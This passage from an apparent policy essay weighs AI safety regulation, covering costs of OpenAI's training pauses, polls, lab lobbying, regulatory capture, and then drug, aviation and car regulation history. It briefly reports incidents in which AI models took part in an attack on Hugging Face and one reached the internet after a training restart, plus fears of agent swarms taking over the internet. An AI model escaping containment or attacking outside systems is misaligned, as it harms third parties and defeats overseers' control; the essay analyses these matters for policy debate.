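(days of delay ÷ 365) × growth in yearly revenue.

Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources. If its figure is right and revenue would otherwise double to $140 billion a year later, an 11-day delay would cost OpenAI about $2.1 billion, far more than any estimate of the cost of filing reports. This estimate is probably too high, because engineers can make up some lost time and models already on sale keep earning money.

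OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on one part of the clean-up, a review of about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. A year at that rate would cost about $180 million, or roughly 0.3% of $70 billion. Kwon also said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". This is a larger commitment, but still less than the quarter that Gan's model of racing companies required for safety.

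Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Nine days after the second pause began, Reuters published *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). OpenAI's valuation in March had been $852 billion. This doesn't show that the pauses cost OpenAI nothing, since it had released GPT-6 Astra between the two valuations and investors might have offered more without the incidents.

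The effect on competition is also hard to isolate. Two days into OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which took first place on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of model performance. The 11-day pause had only just started, so it can't explain that result. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more, because it left the company with no new flagship model to release in October. But Anthropic took the lead soon after suspending some of its own training, so a short, partial pause need not be ruinous. These cases don't show how much a year-long pause would hurt a company, since rivals would have much longer to catch up.

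### Whether companies correct themselves

Opponents of new rules can point to a good deal of self-correction by OpenAI. The company announced that it had played a part in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding out. It invited outside investigators, halted training twice and began reviewing agent activity back to November 2025. The review uncovered the Medicare breach, which Australia's security agencies had missed. No AI law required OpenAI to do any of this, and it could change its procedures in weeks, while a legislature might have taken years.

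But Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI discussed the wiki publicly only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI's first repairs were not enough, and another model reached the internet about three weeks after the largest training run restarted. OpenAI also set narrow terms for the outside investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warnings in May. The investigators agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded, which are the main questions in an argument about self-regulation.

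OpenAI was also under legal pressure. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. A company may correct itself quickly because it fears what governments will do otherwise, in which case its good behaviour is partly a result of existing laws and the threat of new ones.

The record so far suggests that OpenAI is better at fixing known faults than at finding faults early or telling the people affected. This is a stronger argument for compulsory reporting and outside checks than for licences.

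OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once fought (Constantin, 2026). It proposes mandatory monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could breach an outsider's security and expose confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the wiki incident, where nothing was stolen. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) suggested that the change might also hinder competitors. That is plausible, because OpenAI already requires such monitoring for its most capable models and would pay little extra. But a rule can be useful even if the company proposing it also gains from it.

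Better evidence could show which reading is closer to the truth. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, favour letting companies design their own precautions while governments check their claims. One way to check is to have an outside team search a random sample of the same records as the company, without seeing its results. The overlap between the two searches gives an estimate of how many incidents there were:

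total incidents ≈ company's count × outsiders' count ÷ incidents both found.

Suppose the company finds 100 incidents in the sample and the outsiders find 50. If 40 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 125, and the company has found most of them. If only 10 appear on both, the estimate rises to about 500, and the company has missed four out of five. The two teams would need different search methods, because teams that tend to miss the same incidents would underestimate the total.

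Disclosure times would also help show whether the law matters. New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect in January 2027. If companies then report covered incidents within days but still take weeks to report incidents the law doesn't cover, the law is probably making a difference. If they report both equally fast, voluntary norms may be the main reason.

The strongest evidence would be a company that paused over a danger no outsider knew about, even though it expected to lose its lead. OpenAI's second pause comes close because it began before the public heard of the incident, but by then the company was already under investigation over the first incident.

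## What the public, researchers and companies say they want

Opinion surveys can show which rules people would accept and what they would give up for them, but not whether the rules would work. A voter who wants AI tested before release, for example, can't know whether the tests would find anything. The most useful questions include a trade-off, since almost everyone favours safety when they don't have to give anything up for it.

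### Safety or speed

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

The question's wording probably raised support for the rules. "Maintaining" them sounds like leaving things as they are. Gallup also didn't specify which rules it meant, so someone who cares only about data security would give the same answer as someone who fears a catastrophe.

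Other pollsters offered different choices. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes, respondents chose between caution and staying ahead of countries like China. In a later poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 1,002 voters chose between the public interest and innovation. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, asked 1,228 people two questions for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

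| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if slower | Develop fast, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Transformer, January 2025 | Safety rules and government approval before release | No regulation of developers | 73% to 7% |
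| Transformer, January 2025 | Ban more powerful AI | No regulation | 48% to 18% |

The 48% who would ban more powerful AI seem to have been mostly rejecting a lack of rules, since their only other option was no regulation at all. In September 2026, a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026) found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people would rather slow it down.

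Mentioning China also changes people's answers, though less than opponents of regulation might expect. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But when America's New Majority Project asked in 2024 whether Chinese leadership in AI or rapid development at home was the greater risk to American safety, a plurality chose Chinese leadership. Most of the CBS respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down.

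Support for regulation has grown since pollsters first asked these questions. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation, up six points since December, and 12% want less. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was moving too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

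A politician could safely conclude from these answers that voters would accept safety rules and some delay. The answers don't show how much delay, because "more slowly" could mean a month or ten years. Someone who accepts a month's delay might refuse to wait a year for a cancer drug, and none of these questions would reveal that.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers are more divided than voters about speed. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the source of Jones's 5% and 10% figures for the risk of catastrophe. About 70% thought safety research deserved a higher priority. But when asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Evidently many researchers who see a real chance of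 disaster still don't favor slowing down.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted replied. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of those who replied gave extinction or something equally bad at least a 10% chance. Based on the lower figure, the share of everyone contacted who holds that view could range from about 6% (0.38 × 0.15), if all the people who didn't reply disagree, to about 91%, if they all agree. Neither extreme is likely, but a large number of replies doesn't rule them out.

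Experts and the public agree more about regulating AI than about its likely effects. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But similar shares of experts (56%) and the public (58%) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

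Professional forecasters see less danger. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Even the experts' estimate is well below the 2.4% risk over ten years at which spending becomes worthwhile in Jones's model once all the costs are counted, because their 3% covers nearly eight decades.

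Both groups, however, badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The experts gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. It happened in July 2025. Forecasters who were wrong about this could still be right about whether AI will kill everyone, but their record weakens the case for dismissing the danger on the grounds that the necessary capabilities are decades away.

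### What people inside the companies ask for

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists chief executives and chief scientists among the signers. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signers wanted to prepare for a future slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one.

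The signers' opinion deserves some weight because they see models before the public does, and many would lose money if their employers grew more slowly. But they were self-selected, so the letter doesn't show what the typical employee thinks. Signing was also easy, because nobody had to give anything up yet.

Two months later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must slow down now, partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development and partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and finally coordinating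 with authoritarian governments.

Amodei also explains that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He says an extra year or two with today's models could "greatly reduce" the risk. In Gan's scenario, a later pause beats an immediate one only if safety research becomes much more productive in the meantime, and Amodei claims that it already has. He may well be right, but he also runs an AI company, and outsiders would need to see what the research has achieved before they could rely on his judgement.

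*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit both the pace of development and AI's ability to improve itself without people. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

OpenAI's position changed more. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (March 2025) described AI companies as having moved from begging for regulation to talking about beating China. By September 2026, Lehane, an OpenAI executive, wanted Congress to pass mandatory national rules before its session ended (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). His proposed rules would cover testing, independent assessment, security and incident reports, and would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models.

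### "Go ahead"

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He argued that they are the frontier, so they don't need a law to set its pace. Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Urges OpenAI, Anthropic to Voluntarily Slow Down* quotes him warning that if they refuse, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He adds that they already have good commercial reasons for caution, because customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

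Mark Zuckerberg also doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down, and has pointed out that Meta voluntarily delayed a model over safety concerns. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses are further examples, so Sacks is right that a company can stop something it considers dangerous.

Sacks's test of the companies' motives doesn't work, though. Suppose two companies each value their position at 3 if both slow down and at 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer a rule that slowed them equally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes this dilemma to the labs. A company in that position would refuse to slow down alone and ask for regulation, which is also what Sacks would expect from a company that wanted to cripple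 its competitors.

The companies could try to reach an agreement without the government. The legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked them to do this in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. An exemption for safety agreements would address much of Sacks's objection without creating a new regulator, although officials would have to make sure the companies didn't use it to fix prices.

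China is less likely to participate. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". This isn't surprising, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips away from China.

### Would the rules protect the companies that want them?

The economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why an industry might welcome regulation. Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors and lets five firms charge 100 million customers an extra $5 a year. Each firm gains $100 million and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while no customer will put much effort into fighting over $5. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

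In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) also quotes his description of a proposed federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", where models would queue like drivers at a licensing office.

Smaller companies expect regulation to hurt them. In 2022 the appliedAI initiative in Munich surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the planned AI Act. Half thought it would slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving abroad. About a third believed their systems would count as high-risk, well above the Commission's estimate of 5–15%. Either the sample contained unusually risky businesses or many founders overestimated how far the law would reach. Such fears can still discourage investment, but the survey does not show how many firms later left Europe.

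Most of the frontier laws in force and the companies' recent proposals exempt start-ups. The highest outside estimate of the cost of the proposed federal reporting rule is $815,500 a year. That is 0.16% of revenue for a company just over California's $500 million revenue threshold, which is too little to keep anyone out of the market.

A licence requirement might favour established companies. They can keep selling their old models while they wait for approval of new ones, but a challenger with only one model earns nothing until the regulator approves it. Rules that require monitoring or recalls could also hurt developers who publish their models' weights. OpenAI's Lehane says that safety law shouldn't become a way to restrict open models. Whether the company keeps to that position when Congress drafts the details would be a good test of its intentions.

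The companies' lobbying record doesn't fit the simplest version of Stigler's theory. OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, including some it had previously lobbied against. A company that saw regulation as protection from competitors would have supported these bills from the start.

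A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI fought regulation while it could win, then began helping to write the rules once they looked inevitable. By September it was under investigation, Congress was considering several bills, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. The timing fits both explanations, and both could be true.

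Anthropic's proposals are harder to explain as regulatory capture. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. A company that wanted protection would instead ask for a national law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

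Capture can also happen after a law passes, if a company's evaluators come to depend on it. Embedded evaluators need the company's permission to see its secrets, and Zvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. The risk of evaluators becoming dependent is greatest under the lighter rules, which are otherwise the hardest to accuse of capture. Lawmakers could reduce it by giving evaluators a legal right of access and funding them from a fee that companies can't withhold.

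### Officials with the power to block a model

Sacks worries about companies controlling their regulator, but a regulator with too much power over companies could be worse, especially if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect. A government could punish its critics and demand access for surveillance as a condition of approval.

The risk that officials will abuse the power to block releases belongs in the break-even calculation. Suppose the power prevents $3 billion of expected harm a year and costs $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. A 2% chance each year of abuse that does $50 billion of damage adds an expected loss of $1 billion, which cancels the gain. All these figures are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of abuse.

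Americans seem to want AI regulated but don't seem to trust the people who would regulate it. Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI better, and only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it. This suggests having outsiders test models and publish their findings, and allowing officials to act only on those findings.

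Other safeguards come from ordinary administrative law. A statute can list the only grounds for blocking a model, set a deadline after which the company may proceed, and let a court review the decision quickly. The FRONTIER Act's limit of "imminent catastrophic risk" is one attempt to restrict the grounds. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but he would also restrict the government's own use of AI. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, lists limits on autonomous weapons within the country, stronger privacy protection, and a right for citizens to use AI in their dealings with the state.

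These safeguards would slow a regulator down in a real emergency, and a government determined to abuse its power might ignore them. But officials can restrict AI models even if no licensing law passes. The export-control directive of June 2026 took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable out of use altogether for several weeks, and officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Export-control decisions are largely exempt from ordinary court review. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal could therefore leave officials with less room for abuse than they have now, provided it also stopped them from using export controls to bypass it.

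## The record of regulating medicines, aircraft and cars

Governments have had the power to block new medicines and aircraft for decades. Cars are regulated too, but American carmakers don't need the government's approval before selling a new model. All three industries now make much safer products than they did in 1960, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from regulation.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

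From 1938, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. Around 1960, doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data until news of the birth defects in Europe led the company to withdraw its application.

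Congress responded with a stricter law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. No drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it, however long that took, and the agency gained control over tests on people. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about high prices for drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Kefauver would have succeeded without thalidomide.

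So it was the old law that protected Americans from thalidomide. The benefit was probably large, because West Germany, with about a third of America's population, had several thousand cases of birth defects from the drug. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where doctors had handed out samples in loosely supervised trials.

Critics reply that the United States was lucky. Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide and might well have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug off the market. Rats and mice, the usual test animals, are largely resistant to the damage. Kelsey's delay still helped because it gave doctors abroad time to notice harm that no test had found, but a delay only helps in this way if another country uses the drug first.

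### The drugs that never arrived

Peltzman, an economist, asked whether the 1962 law was worth its cost. He used the size of the drug market to explain how many new compounds companies had introduced each year from 1948 to 1962, and projected the pattern forward. Without the law, he predicted about 41 new compounds a year. Companies actually introduced 16. He then estimated the effect on consumers in 1970, when they spent $5 billion on drugs:

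| Effect | Yearly value |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because useful drugs never came out | $300–400 million loss |
| Higher prices because fewer new drugs competed | $50 million loss |
| Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | $100–150 million gain at most, probably less than half that |

Overall, the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines. Peltzman argued that little money had been wasted on ineffective drugs before the law, since doctors soon stopped prescribing them. This paper leaves out safety, but he reports that counting unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs in a longer study increased the estimated loss.

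Critics reply that the law did not cause the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman blames the law for whatever part of the decline his model can't explain. Companies may have run out of easy discoveries, and better science made testing more expensive. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

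Comparison with Britain gives a rough check on the law's effect, because Britain had the same science and a worse experience of thalidomide but didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That suggests the law caused much of the American decline in new drugs. The comparison may understate the law's effect, since American companies had discovered many of the drugs sold in Britain.

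The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this claim. Experts don't agree on which drugs are important, but most academic lists show a decline. New compounds from 1957–61 accounted for 20% of drug sales by the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those from 1967–71.

A better reply is that Peltzman underestimated the waste. In his own data, an American Medical Association panel judged 16 of 80 new compounds from 1960–62 to be unproven, inferior to other drugs or needlessly expensive, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share fell by half, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and Peltzman treated it as too weak to show an improvement. He also studied only new compounds, although before 1962 companies introduced seven times as many combinations and copies of existing drugs as new compounds,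 and the panel was very critical of combinations. By 1984, an FDA review of drugs that the agency had approved on safety alone had found nearly a third of the products ineffective (1,051 of 3,443).

The FDA has also made mistakes by being too lenient. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes how the agency's experts looked at 14 studies of phenylephrine, a decongestant, only a few of which showed any benefit. They passed it anyway, and it stayed on sale for another 50 years.

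The case that the 1962 law went too far is still strong for drugs that patients urgently need. According to the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms. *Peltzman Revisited* estimated that the fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That supports having a regulator that can speed up in an emergency, but not necessarily abolishing approval.

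### How sure a regulator should be

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a bad drug or by rejecting a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA worries too much about the first mistake because newspapers write about people killed by bad drugs, while those who died waiting for good ones lie in an "invisible graveyard".

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, turn this complaint into a calculation. Drug trials normally use a threshold of 2.5%, meaning that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking good enough to pass. A looser threshold approves more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones. The best threshold minimises

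(chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it × harm from side effects) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it × harm from the disease),

plus the harm done during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug and everyone else waits for a good one.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, explain where the numbers come from. They measure harm on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death), using American data on deaths and disability. Side effects score 0.07 for every drug, and each drug has an even chance of working. Their results include:

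| Disease | Harm from the disease | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, a conventional trial with a 2.5% significance threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a good drug causes expected harm of 0.036 per patient after the trial, almost all of it from rejecting good drugs. The proposed trial cuts the expected harm to 0.014 with fewer volunteers. The usual threshold is too lax for prostate cancer and diabetes. The 2019 version gives similar thresholds, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

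These thresholds depend heavily on the share of tested drugs that work. If that share is 60% instead of 50%, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2%. If only one drug in ten works, the same formulas give a threshold of about 4%, not far from the present rule. Most drugs that doctors have tried against pancreatic cancer have failed, so one in ten is quite plausible. The calculation also leaves out money, and the risk that companies will test weak drugs more often once approval is easier.

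Still, using the same threshold for a deadly disease and a mild one is hard to defend. The FDA has faster programmes for serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the programmes' published descriptions that the threshold changes. New FDA guidance covers Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. But the first approach it proposes still starts from the chance of approving a useless drug, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes.

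### Why flying became safer

Crashes frightened customers away from early airlines, and the industry asked for the 1926 law that began federal regulation of American aviation. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must approve each new design and the manufacturer's production process, and every aircraft needs its own certificate. A new design can take five to nine years to certify.

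Much of the aviation safety system deals with what happens after approval. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes. It cannot make rules, so it can criticise the FAA's without having any of its own to defend. Pilots can also report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and prompt reporting usually protects them from penalties for unintentional violations.

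That scheme followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

Arnold Barnett of MIT has tracked the risk of flying for decades. He prefers to count deaths per boarding because this gives the fraction of passengers who died on their journeys, as Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) explains. His worldwide figures appear in newmobility.news' *MIT: 'risk of dying in a plane crash has halved every decade'* (2024):

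| Period | Boardings for each passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of 39. Barnett mainly credits technology, such as systems that warn pilots of a possible collision. But Congress ordered airlines to install those systems after a 1986 collision over Los Angeles, so in this case regulation spread the technology.

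Comparing countries helps a little to separate the effect of regulation from that of better technology. Airlines worldwide fly Boeing and Airbus planes, yet passengers face a far greater risk in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Better aircraft can't explain that gap, although money for maintenance, training and airports may explain as much of it as regulation does. The riskier countries are now safer than the leading ones were a few decades ago, which suggests that technology improves safety even where oversight is weak.

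Airlines also have commercial reasons to be careful. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) that airlines' shares fell after crashes for which the airline was to blame but not after other crashes. No study isolates certification's contribution to safety, and there is no unregulated airline industry to use as a comparison.

The best evidence of overregulation comes from small private planes. Certifying new equipment cost so much that many owners kept flying with designs from the 1950s, and in 2017 the FAA replaced many detailed requirements with general safety goals. A rule that makes flying more expensive can also lead to deaths, because some people will drive instead, which is more dangerous. That is why the FAA decided in 2005 not to make parents buy separate seats for babies, although the safety board had asked it to.

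### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the design better than any official, but they have a conflict of interest because the manufacturer pays them.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically, relying on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led the software to force two planes into dives, and 346 people died. During development, Boeing had changed the software so that it could act in many more situations. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about this change. Those officials left the software out of their training report, and many pilots had never heard of it.

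The FAA made another mistake after the first crash. It estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the company had a strong financial reason to prevent them and still failed. That weakens the argument that reputation and liability are enough to keep products safe. It also weakens the argument for certification, because the FAA had approved the plane. Congress's 2020 reforms still let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking for the FAA, but gave the agency more control over which employees do it and required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information. Both crashes happened in Barnett's 2018–22 period, which was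 still the safest on record.

### What car standards achieved

Nearly 50,000 people died on American roads in 1965, the year Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. Congress authorised national standards a year later. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so they avoid most of the delay that drug companies face. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests a sample of cars and can order recalls.

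NHTSA estimates the cost by having contractors take vehicles apart and price the safety equipment. It estimates the benefits from crash records. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, combine the two for 1968 to 2019, and try to separate equipment that carmakers added voluntarily from equipment they added because of the standards:

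| | Cost, including fuel | Full benefit | Economic benefit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because of the standards | $586 billion | $10.9 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Voluntary | $464 billion | $6.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

The last column counts savings such as medical bills and lost work but puts no value on the lives saved. According to Collision Repair's *Half-century study*, NHTSA credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths. Kahane's earlier *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards* put the cost at $544,482 per life saved in 2002, about a twentieth of the $10 million that regulators now consider worth paying to save a life.

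These figures come from the agency that wrote the standards, and nobody can observe what carmakers would have installed without them. But even if the standards caused all $586 billion of the cost, they would break even by producing only about 5% of the full benefit credited to them, or 26% of the economic benefit.

The effect of safety technology and rules also depended on drivers. Seat belts saved 404,000 lives from 1975 to 2019, according to NHTSA, but only about one American in seven wore one in the early 1980s. Use reached 90% after states made it compulsory, so some of the benefit is due to those laws.

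### Whether drivers cancelled the gains

Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without compulsory safety equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman projected earlier trends forward and found no reduction in deaths. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully. To cancel the gain completely, they would need to have 20% more crashes of the same severity. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians did.

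This matters for NHTSA's figures because its estimates for devices like seat belts mostly compare how people fare in crashes, so they would leave out any extra crashes the devices led to.

Later research mostly went against him. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1984) that reasonable changes to his statistical model produced a different answer, in which the standards saved lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used the different dates on which states made seat belts compulsory. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA claimed, and found no significant sign of more careless driving. Pedestrian deaths fell from about 7,500 in 1975 to 4,100 in 2009 while cars became safer, which would be odd if drivers had become much more reckless. (They have risen sharply since.)

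Drivers may still offset a small part of the gain, and some standards were mistakes. NHTSA originally required airbags powerful enough to protect an adult man without a seat belt. By 2008 airbags had killed nearly 300 people in minor crashes, many of them children. Most died in cars from before the 1998 model year, the first after the agency allowed weaker airbags. But airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives overall. NHTSA's 2014 rule on rear-view cameras cost about $16 million to $26 million per life saved by its own estimate, well above the usual limit. Congress had ordered the rule after parents backed over their own children.

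### Are these cases typical?

The White House budget office's 2017 report on ten years of major federal rules estimated yearly benefits of about $290 billion to $910 billion and yearly costs of about $80 billion to $115 billion, or benefits between 2.5 and 11 times the costs. The benefits NHTSA attributes to its car standards were nearly 19 times the costs.

The totals call for caution because agencies supply the figures, usually before a rule takes effect, and have a reason to make their rules look good. The budget office found in 2005 that agencies overestimate benefits more often than they overestimate costs. Even so, half the lowest benefit figure would still exceed the highest cost figure.

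More seriously, the totals include only the small minority of rules for which agencies put a dollar value on both costs and benefits. Most of the benefits come from air-pollution rules and depend on estimates of how many people soot kills. A good total can also include bad rules, such as the rear-view camera rule.

The totals can't settle the dispute over drug approval either, because the 1962 law is too old to appear in them. Even a new law of that kind would be hard to include, since an agency would have to estimate the value of drugs that companies decided not to develop. Peltzman had to model the whole drug market to estimate that value, and economists were still arguing about his answer half a century later.

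## The record of regulating nuclear technology, gene splicing and ozone-depleting chemicals

Fallout from a reactor, an engineered germ or a gas that destroys the ozone layer can harm people in countries that had no say in the matter, while a bad drug or an unsafe car mostly harms people in the country that allows it. Governments have had very uneven results controlling dangers that cross borders through national safety rules, voluntary pauses, and treaties with and without inspections.

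### What safety rules did to the cost of reactors

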